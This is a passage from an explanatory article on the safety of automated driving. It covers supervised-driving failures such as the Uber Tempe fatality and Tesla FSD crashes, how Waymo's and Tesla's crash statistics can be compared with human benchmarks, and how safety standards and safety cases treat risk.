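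This weakens the argument that a better system makes a supervised car safer. If the software makes a tenth as many errors but drivers miss ten times as large a share of them, just as many errors go uncorrected. In the flight simulator, the share of missed failures rose from 18 to 67 per cent, and a system would have to make about 73 per cent fewer errors to offset that rise. The figures do not transfer directly to roads, where drivers have their own lives at stake and mistakes are often easier to see. But drivers also do other things, such as talking, eating or changing the music.

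### A test driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator was behind the wheel to supervise the car. In its 2019 final report, the NTSB found that the warning came too late and that the operator was not watching the road.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded its record of her previous movement, and it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, so the car warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before hitting Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

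The operator had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The car had been travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), or 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² stops from that speed in 57 metres. In the dark, a person might not have seen Herzberg as early as the sensors did, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or hit her at a lower speed.

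The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber, which had replaced teams of two operators with one person per car. Uber's managers could check on operators afterwards using a camera inside the car, but rarely did.

This operator had training, and supervising the car was her job. People who buy a car with driver assistance usually have no such training, and they use the assistance to make driving less work.

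A warning at the first detection would have given the operator 5.6 seconds, twice the average takeover time. But the software had not identified Herzberg as a person in danger at that point. If it had warned about every object it could not classify, the operator would have heard many false alarms and might have learned to ignore them.

### Fairfield and Katy

Late on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove at motorway speed into a section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, where police had closed four lanes with flares and cones after an earlier fatal crash. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. According to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*, the 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep and the car was in Full Self-Driving (FSD) mode.

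Digital Trends noted that investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was active. The California Highway Patrol gave no details about whether the system had been on throughout, according to Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on*. The car's data could show whether it was. If the driver's account is correct, the software failed to respond to a closed road and the monitoring system failed to stop a sleeping man from using it. If FSD was off, the crash is not evidence about supervision.

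A similar crash had happened in Fullerton, California, in June 2024, when a Tesla hit a parked police car that had its emergency lights on. An officer standing beside the police car jumped clear. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County* (2024) reports that the driver admitted using his phone while the car was in self-driving mode. Police did not confirm which system, if any, was active in that case either.

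At about 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, failed to turn right at the end of a residential street and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports preliminary findings from the car's data that the driver had engaged FSD, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) on a street with a limit of 30 mph (48 km/h).

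An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) said these findings suggest the software was not to blame. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and nobody has established why the driver accelerated. According to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, he said he had switched on FSD while changing the music and then "passed out". He never braked in the final minutes. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, and the victim's family is suing him and Tesla.

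A driver can correct the software's errors but can also overrule it when it is right, a possibility the redundancy argument leaves out. Carmakers let the accelerator override the system because a driver may need to get out of the way when the software brakes for no reason. Limiting the override could still help. Full acceleration is rarely the right response on a street that ends at a house, and software with map data could block it there. The limit would need to work even when the software was wrong about the road ahead.

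The public often cannot learn which of these failures caused a crash. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported in November that redacted federal filings listed driver assistance as engaged in three more fatal crashes. Without knowing when the car issued any warning and when the driver first acted, outsiders cannot tell whether the driver ignored an alert or never received one.

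### Warnings in poor visibility

NHTSA's investigation EA26002 is about those missing times. It concerns FSD's "degradation detection", the function that should recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver. Unlike most perception problems, impaired cameras could produce the internal sign that fail-safe design needs, provided that the car detects how badly they are impaired.

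NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarizes the preliminary investigation, which covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. A driver who takes 2.72 seconds to act can make little use of a warning one second before impact. NHTSA also learned of similar crashes from Tesla's replies. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

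In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can precede a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends. NHTSA (2026) also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related. It has not concluded that the cars have a defect.

In July, NHTSA wrote to Tesla that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD's view was impaired, or that they were responsible for intervening. In the letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked for the time from an obstruction first appearing to its detection, from detection to the warning, and from the warning to the system switching off. These figures would show how much of the available time passes before the driver learns of the problem.

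A driver may clearly see the vehicle ahead in conditions where the camera cannot detect it, but have no reason to think the car has missed it. If the car has braked for every other vehicle that day, the driver will probably expect it to brake for this one too, and the earlier calculation shows how little time there is to realize that it won't.

Tesla has updated its detection system, and its own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data had eliminated the problem with glare. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had introduced the update or which cars had it. The count of nine is also uncertain, because Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data had prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly.

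Cars using FSD may also make mistakes without warning when visibility is good. NHTSA is separately investigating traffic violations by these cars, which appear to happen most often at junctions. A driver whose car pulls away at a red light may have only a second or two to stop it, even with a clear view.

### Cameras, alerts and handover times

Defenders of supervised driving reply that the car can monitor the driver, and RDW relied heavily on such monitoring when it approved FSD. Tesla's cars do this mainly with a camera in the cabin.

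The camera that monitors the driver must see the driver's eyes. According to Tesla's manual, as reported by Digital Trends, camera monitoring does not activate if the light is poor, something covers the camera, or the driver's sunglasses or hat hide the eyes. In July 2026, someone filmed a driver who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h on the Trans-Canada Highway, wearing large sunglasses, with two children in the car. One video cannot show how common this is, but the system could be designed not to engage when the driver's eyes are hidden.

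Warnings also take time. Suppose a car reacts after the driver has looked away for 5 seconds and takes another 10 to reach its final alarm. At 120 km/h, it travels 500 metres in those 15 seconds. If the driver is unconscious, the car must then stop by itself, and stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous.

Warnings change how drivers behave. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a study of 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month and received about 3,900 attention warnings over more than 12,000 miles. The drivers learned to respond faster, so fewer warnings escalated. But a driver can learn to silence the alarm by nudging the wheel, and the Institute cautioned that responding faster did not necessarily make the drivers more attentive.

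Even a driver who looks at the road may not intervene. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. Then the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary vehicle or a rubbish bag, and the car did not brake for it. Twenty-one people (28 per cent) saw the object but hit it while looking at it, because they expected the car to deal with it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits.

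People may be more trusting on a test track because they assume the researchers would not let them get hurt, and most participants did avoid the object. But the result is still a serious problem for camera monitoring, because a camera would have classified all 21 drivers as attentive.

In December 2023 Tesla also tried to improve supervision by recalling about 2.03 million vehicles in the United States, because Autopilot's controls were not enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software update with more prominent warnings and a way to suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing its own tests and crashes in updated cars. Digital Trends notes that such a recall can have a high completion rate even if the update does not work, because the rate only measures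 how many cars received it.

Crashes after a recall do not prove that the recall failed, because it could have prevented many others. To measure its effect, NHTSA would need to compare similar trips before and after the update, including how often drivers looked away and how often they missed the system's mistakes. The recall concerned Autopilot, so its results may not apply to FSD, which has different software and now relies mainly on the cabin camera to monitor drivers.

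A slow driver is less of a danger at Level 3 than at Level 2, because a Level 3 car can bring itself to a stop if the driver does not respond. Under UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, the car normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds after a request to take over before it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car continues to drive itself during that time, covering 333 metres at 120 km/h. Ten seconds is enough for most people in the experiments, but not all. Wang and Zhou cite an earlier study in which drivers who were in no danger took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

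A longer handover does not help when the system has not recognised its mistake. If a Level 3 car fails to detect a stationary lorry, the lorry will not trigger a request for the driver to take over, and the driver is allowed to be watching a film.

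## What crash records can show

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo calls its robotaxis "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". Tesla makes a similar claim for cars that still need a supervising driver. Crash records can test such claims sooner for injuries than for deaths. A large fleet drives enough in a few weeks to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers, but deaths are so rare that hundreds of millions of miles may be too few for the same comparison.

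### How many miles without a death

Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently, at an average rate of *r* per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is then e^(−*rn*). To show with 95 per cent confidence that its car's rate is below *r*, a company needs so many miles without a death that a car with rate *r* would have had only a 5 per cent chance of the same record:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

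At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American average a decade ago, *n* is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this figure well known in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover the distance.

A car twice as safe as the average would probably fail this test, because it would have a mean of 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and only a 22 per cent chance of having none. After one death, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 435 million miles, and after two to about 580 million.

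Fleets have grown much larger since 2016. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It drove about 51 million of those miles in the last three months of that period, and at that pace the fleet would cover 275 million miles in 16 months.

Waymo's cars have not driven those miles without a death. Tucson.com's *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit him. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the test counts every fatal crash regardless of fault, as the human figures do.

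The figure of 1.09 is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi, because it covers all American roads, including motorways and country roads. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides a better one. Excluding freeways, human drivers in and around the cities where Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024 were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, and at this rate about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

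Waymo drove 50 million miles in those years and had no fatal crash. Average human drivers would have had 1.1 over the same distance, with a one in three chance of none, so the record is weak evidence that Waymo is safer. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about six. Waymo could have only one over that distance and still show a lower rate at 95 per cent confidence, though with two it would narrowly miss that threshold. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries.

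### Waymo's figures for injuries

The table compares Waymo's crashes up to June 2026 with the number that Waymo estimates average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Some of the counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals that account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes and treat the estimate for human drivers as exact.

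| Crashes with | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

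On these figures, the claim "more than 10 times safer" is right for serious injuries and for pedestrians, but for injuries of any kind, the cars are between five and six times as safe.

The serious-injury figure is the least stable because it is based on three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it is classed that way in the police report, and lists its severity as unknown until the report arrives. If three more crashes were later counted as serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 per cent.

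City figures can be weaker still. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the miles covered by its June announcement, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that rate, they would have had a 30 per cent chance of having none. The same result in Los Angeles is much stronger evidence, because human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes there.

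Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against an estimated 404 for human drivers. In rear-end crashes, it had 88 against 169, a reduction of only 48 per cent. A car that obeys red lights and watches in every direction can avoid most junction crashes, but it has much less control over a driver approaching from behind.

These results agree with earlier peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) found 92 per cent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer with injured cyclists over 56.7 million miles. The reductions have held while the mileage grew almost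 fortyfold. Waymo publishes the mileage and a list of the crashes, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

### Building the human benchmark

Nobody records human driving as closely as Waymo records its cars, so researchers have to estimate a comparable figure for human drivers. This is difficult mainly because companies and human drivers report different crashes. From 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order required companies to report any physical contact involving a driverless car. In June 2025, NHTSA added a property-damage minimum for the less severe crashes. Human drivers usually report a crash to the police only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report it even then.

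Between 2021 and 2024 Waymo reported 372 driverless crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. That is 83 per cent above the 4.06 per million that police recorded for human drivers, but the comparison is misleading because many of the 372 crashes were trivial. In Waymo's data up to June 2026, 41 per cent of collisions changed neither vehicle's speed by even 1 mph.

Teoh and colleagues read the companies' description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They kept 64 of the 372 crashes, including doubtful cases. This gives a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the rate for human drivers.

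The researchers' judgement of which crashes were reportable is subjective, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Waymo would have matched the human rate with about 203 reportable crashes, which would mean the researchers had misjudged 139 of the 308 they rejected. Their judgements are also consistent with police involvement, which the reports across all companies mention in 68 per cent of the crashes they judged reportable and 16 per cent of those they rejected.

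NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to 3.77 per million miles. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

Location has an even larger effect. Crashes are more frequent in dense city centres, where robotaxis do much of their driving, so Waymo gives the most weight to human crashes in the areas where its cars drive most. Its benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. IIHS used the whole built-up region, including Oakland and other places the robotaxis did not serve, and got 1.27. Against these benchmarks, Waymo calculates that its cars reduced injury crashes in San Francisco by 90 per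 cent, while IIHS calculates 76 per cent. Waymo's benchmark more closely matches the streets its cars use, but IIHS's needs fewer modelling choices.

Comparing an autonomous fleet's crash record with the wrong national rate can nearly double the cars' apparent risk. American police reported 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The rate for crashed vehicles is the right comparison because a fleet's crashes are counted by its own vehicles.

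Researchers must also choose which human drivers to include. Both studies include all drivers, even those who are drunk, distracted or in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports an objection that such comparisons mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested a similar idea by comparing liability claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. The comparison does not separate sober, attentive drivers from the rest, and nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive.

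### An independent count

IIHS has no stake in Waymo's success, although it had to rely on Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions. In its results, a rate ratio of 1 means that Waymo and human drivers had the same number of crashes per mile.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
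| Waymo hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Involved a motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |

The two methods give similar estimates of the reduction in injury crashes. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. IIHS reports lower rates, 0.28 and 1.49, because it leaves out minor complaints and does not correct for under-reporting. The rate for Waymo's cars is 0.18 times the human rate in the first analysis and 0.19 times in the second. This is good evidence that the overall reduction does not come from a favourable choice of method.

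The studies' results for cyclists differ. Three crashes are too few to show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers, and the interval runs from 62 per cent fewer crashes to more than three times as many. Waymo's later figures cover over five times the distance, but they use a much higher human benchmark of about 0.24 injury crashes involving cyclists per million miles, whereas IIHS found 0.05 police-reported crashes of this kind.

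Applying IIHS's benchmarks to Waymo's 271 million miles gives a rough estimate of 23 crashes with pedestrians and 14 with cyclists for human drivers, compared with Waymo's 7 and 9. This comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage because its counts include minor injuries that police might never hear about. The evidence that Waymo has fewer crashes with pedestrians is still strong, but the difference for cyclists could be chance, and that evidence depends on getting the benchmark right.

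### Empty cars and other companies

Robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure in a crash. In IIHS's sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Of those 31 crashes, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes in which the Waymo had people inside.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much empty cars contribute, across all companies, to the gap between human-driven and driverless vehicles in how often a crash causes injury. In the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 66 per cent of cases involving human-driven vehicles and 28 per cent of those involving driverless ones. For driverless cars with people on board, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap.

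Empty journeys do not explain why Waymo has fewer crashes. Its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and it has 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag deploys in any vehicle, the same reduction as for injuries. Empty journeys also add traffic. If half of a fleet's miles were empty, its risk per mile with a passenger would be twice its risk per mile driven, and a reduction of 82 per cent would become 64 per cent.

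Waymo's crash record does not show how safe other companies' cars are. IIHS found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars between 2021 and 2024, but Cruise had not published comparable mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked the regulator to require every company to report monthly mileage by location.

Jang compared the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. In rear-end crashes between human drivers, there is one striking vehicle for every struck one. In the more severe rear-end crashes involving driverless cars, Jang found that the driverless car struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was struck. Excluding Waymo, the figure was 14, but there were so few crashes that it could be anywhere from 0 to 45.

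A car that brakes abruptly could also produce this result, because more drivers would run into it. For Waymo, at least, this seems unlikely to be the main reason. IIHS estimated that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 per cent less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, though the uncertainty interval narrowly includes the possibility of no difference.

The study also exposes a weakness in the records. Jang used a large language model to classify crashes from the companies' written descriptions. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them from the text, so Jang used the contact data for the rear-end result. IIHS's researchers worked from the same kind of text, so they may have underestimated how often the automated car struck the other vehicle.

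### What Tesla publishes and what it withholds

Tesla publishes the number of miles its customers drive with FSD per collision. The company claims nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* in the newsletter Motorhead (2026). NHTSA publishes Tesla's individual crash reports, but these don't include mileage. Neither source is enough for an independent check, and the two cannot be matched.

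Motorhead, which is highly critical of Tesla, counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments in the reports for January to September 2026, about 170 per cent more than a year earlier. The crash rate per mile rose only if mileage grew by less than that. But the crash reports cover both Autopilot and FSD, while Tesla's safety report gives miles for FSD, so dividing crashes by miles would not give the crash rate of either system.

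The mix of roads complicates Tesla's comparison further. According to Motorhead, roads other than highways accounted for 42 per cent of FSD miles in Tesla's October report, up from 36 per cent a year earlier. Suppose that city streets have three times as many crashes per mile as highways, and that the average driver does 70 per cent of their miles on city streets. An equally skilled driver with Tesla's mix of roads would have 23 per cent fewer crashes per mile. This is a substantial bias, but it could account for only a small part of a ninefold difference. Other differences, such as the age of the cars and who buys them, could add to the bias.

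The definition of a major collision matters too. Tesla counts a collision as major if airbags or similar restraints deploy. Airbags seldom deploy when a car hits a pedestrian, so this measure misses many of the people the software could hurt. A comparison must also use the same measure for both groups of cars. In Waymo's benchmark, 1.06 human-driven vehicles per million miles have an airbag deploy, but 1.61 are in a crash where an airbag deploys in any vehicle. A company that used the first measure for its own cars and the second for all others would appear 34 per cent safer even if its cars were no safer.

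NHTSA's reports could settle some of these questions if outsiders could read them. Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* says Tesla redacted the description in 99.9 per cent of its 3,763 reports as confidential business information, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. IIHS's method depends on reading these descriptions, so nobody could apply it to Tesla. IIHS has asked NHTSA to forbid companies from redacting whole descriptions.

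Tesla's fleet and its use of FSD have grown, so the record of 207 crashes, from May 2026, is not evidence that FSD is getting worse. The number is also not comparable with the 797 Waymo crashes in six months that Infobae reports, because companies must report less severe crashes involving driverless cars that they do not have to report for driver assistance.

Tesla's driverless taxis have driven too little for a firm conclusion. The newsletter Motorhead counts 24 crashes from May to September 2026. Crashes rose from 3 a month to 9 in August and 6 in September, but mileage rose faster. The taxis had driven about 380,000 miles without a supervisor by late July, according to Electrek, and nearly 2 million by the end of September, according to Motorhead. If both figures are right, the rate fell from roughly 24 crashes per million miles to 9, which contradicts Motorhead's claim that the taxis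 became less safe.

Some of those crashes don't show how well the software drives, because a remote operator was steering the car. This happened in five crashes of Tesla's taxis, including two from before they went driverless, but Tesla still reported its automated system as engaged.

### A record of the car and its driver

The problem is much greater for FSD in customers' cars, whose record combines the software's errors with the drivers' corrections. Suppose one system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its drivers catch 99 in 100, while another makes one every million miles and its drivers catch none. Both cause harm once every million miles, so their crash records look the same. Without a driver, the first system would cause harm a hundred times as often and the second no more often than before. The record of supervised driving therefore cannot show whether the car is ready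 to drive alone, however many miles the record covers.

Drivers also choose when to use the system. If they switch it off in snow or at a confusing junction, the hardest miles count as unassisted driving. The assisted miles then look safer than they would if the system had to drive everywhere.

Crash records from supervised automated driving can show whether people crash less with the system than without it. Researchers would need to compare similar drivers in similar cars on the same roads and in the same weather, and count all crashes in both groups, whether or not the system was on at impact. To judge the software alone, they would also need to know how often drivers intervened and what would have happened if they had not.

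### New software

An update can change how the whole fleet drives overnight, so past crash records may not reflect how the cars drive now. Waymo combines the results of all its software versions because separating them would leave too few crashes for each. It argues that most of the miles are recent and that it tests each new version before release.

Analysts could detect a rise in injury crashes after a bad update sooner than a rise in serious-injury crashes, which are much rarer. Waymo drives nearly 4 million miles a week and has about 10 injury crashes every four weeks. If an update doubled that rate, Waymo would have about 20, which analysts would probably notice. At its past rate, Waymo would have about one serious-injury crash every two quarters, or one every quarter if the rate doubled. Analysts could not tell these two rates apart from a single quarter's figures, although those figures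 could show that the new version was still safer than human drivers.

### What an average can hide

Large numbers of ordinary crashes can also hide a serious problem for a small group. If Waymo injured cyclists twice as often as human drivers do, it would have had 130 such crashes instead of 9, but its reduction in all injury crashes would still be 70 per cent rather than 82. Koopman's imaginary cars, which killed only children outside schools, are an extreme example. Separate figures for cyclists and pedestrians help, but the published results do not separate children from adults, which may be the most important distinction outside a school.

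The average covers only the places where the cars have driven. None of Waymo's five areas has much snow, and its comparison leaves out motorways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides human benchmarks for motorways, but Waymo says it has not yet driven enough on them for a comparison. In May 2026 it paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, a problem that five years of results from city streets could not have shown.

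## What a safety case can claim on an open road

Crash records come too late to help decide whether a new car, or a new version of its software, should go on the road. A railway engineer can show in advance that a broken wire turns the signal red and that a train can stop safely in front of it. A carmaker has no equivalent safe state to rely on, so it writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In it, the carmaker has to address the harm the car may still do and explain why people should accept that risk.

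Engineers and regulators usually describe the goal as the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, an international standard for the electrical and electronic systems in cars, defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition contains no number, and people can disagree about what it requires. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) argues that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need a common understanding of safety and risk before they can agree on what to expect from automated cars.

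### Rating a hazard when nobody is driving

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the ways in which a malfunction could hurt someone and rate each by how badly people could be hurt (severity), how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter (exposure), and how easily the people involved could still prevent the harm (controllability). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, or no level if ordinary quality control is enough. Level D requires the most rigorous design and testing.

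Suppose a fault makes a car pull gently towards the next lane on a motorway. A crash could kill, and cars spend much of their time on fast roads, so severity and exposure both get the highest rating. But if at least 99 in 100 drivers would correct the pull with a small turn of the wheel, the hazard counts as simply controllable and gets level B. If nobody is at the wheel, engineers would have to rate the hazard as uncontrollable, which raises it to level D. The standard's usual target for random hardware failures then tightens from one failure in 10 million hours to one in 100 million.

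A pedestrian can jump back and the driver in the next lane can brake, but they have not agreed to act as a backup and get no warning. This weakens any claim by the manufacturer that other people still provide some control. The manufacturer could add a function that corrects the pull automatically, but engineers would then have to show that it works when the fault occurs. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes the rating of controllability for cars without drivers as "potentially problematic".

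They also point out that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require anyone to add up the risks from separate hazards. In practice, manufacturers reduce each risk to an acceptable level and then treat the whole car as safe. Suppose a car has 200 independent hazards, each of which causes harm on average once in 100 million hours of driving. Together they cause harm once in 500,000 hours. In a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day, that is about once every 17 days.

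The ratings cover only malfunctions. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in San Francisco was working as designed, so the ratings would not have helped her.

### Scenarios that nobody has listed

ISO 21448 covers harm that cars cause when nothing has broken. The designers may have specified the wrong behaviour or none at all, or the sensors and software may not be good enough. Either weakness can stay hidden until a particular situation, called a triggering condition, exposes it.

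The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. The examples in this table are for a robotaxi near a school.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | A child waits in full view beside a crossing guard | A child crosses in a dinosaur costume, and the car stops although nobody has tested this |
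| Hazardous | A child runs out from behind a parked SUV | The car fails to recognise a crossing guard because its training data contained few people in yellow |

Engineers reduce known hazards by improving the car or by keeping it away from places where they occur. They look for unknown hazards by analysing the design, running simulations and driving many miles, and can then work on the ones they find. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus. Its software tracked the front half of the bus and ignored the back half, and the car drove into the back. Everyone at the company must have known that such buses exist, but presumably nobody knew that the software would handle one this way.

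How well testing uncovers hazards depends on how many kinds there are. Suppose that once in every 100,000 miles, a car gets into a dangerous situation it cannot handle. If there are ten equally common kinds of situation, each occurs about once in a million miles, and 10 million miles of testing will almost certainly reveal them all. If there are 10,000 kinds, each occurs about once in a billion miles. The same testing then reveals about 100 of them, and fixing those makes the car only 1 per cent safer.

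Statisticians call the second pattern heavy-tailed. Koopman and Widen claim only that road hazards might follow it and that developers can't assume otherwise. ISO 21448 allows for improvements after release, but it assumes that developers can remove unreasonable risk before the first car carries the public. If the hazards are heavy-tailed, developers may be unable to tell whether they have removed that risk.

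### A safety case for a robotaxi near a school

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles that Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle. It strongly recommends adding up the risks, and it counts damage to property, animals and the environment as well as injuries to people. The company must also choose safety performance indicators, measurements from the road that show whether its claims still hold. But whoever writes the case largely decides what "safe" means, and a weak definition can make the case easy to prove.

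A company's top-level claim might be that, on school mornings and afternoons, its taxi poses no unreasonable risk to children near a school and drives there at least as well as a competent and careful person. The company could support this with narrower claims, each with evidence, an assumption about other people, and an observation that would prove the claim wrong. This is a short invented example, and a real safety case would contain hundreds of claims.

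| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption about other people | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi knows when it is near a school at a busy time | Comparison of its maps with school timetables; test drives past every school | Schools announce changes to their hours | A taxi passes a school at normal speed while children are arriving |
| It can stop for a child who comes into view 7 metres ahead, on a dry or wet road | Track tests with moving dummies; brake records from rainy days | Children very rarely emerge closer than that | A taxi hits a child who came into view 7 metres away or more |
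| It stays stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights | Simulated and staged bus stops, repeated for every software version | Bus drivers switch on the lights before children get off | A taxi passes a bus while the lights are flashing |
| After a collision, it stays still until it knows that nobody is underneath | Tests with dummies under and beside the car | Remote staff can recognise a person in the camera images | A taxi moves off with someone trapped |
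| If it breaks down, it stops where it does not block a crossing or an ambulance | Tests in which engineers disable parts of the car | Drivers behind notice a stationary taxi in time | A broken-down taxi forces children to walk round it in the road |

The taxi has to drive slowly to meet the second sub-claim. With a half-second delay before braking, it needs 5.3 metres to stop from 13 mph on a dry road, braking at 7 m/s², and 6.3 metres on a wet one, braking at 5 m/s². From 17 mph on a dry road, it needs 7.9 metres, so the claim would fail at that speed even if there were no collision.

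The claim also leaves some children unprotected. If a child appears 3.5 metres ahead of a taxi doing 13 mph, the taxi hits her at about 11 mph even on a dry road. The company therefore needs to know how often children emerge that close. If it happens once in a million passes and the fleet passes schools 10,000 times a day at these hours, a child would run out too close to a taxi about once every 100 school days. The company must state this figure in the safety case, because it is the risk that it wants a regulator to accept.

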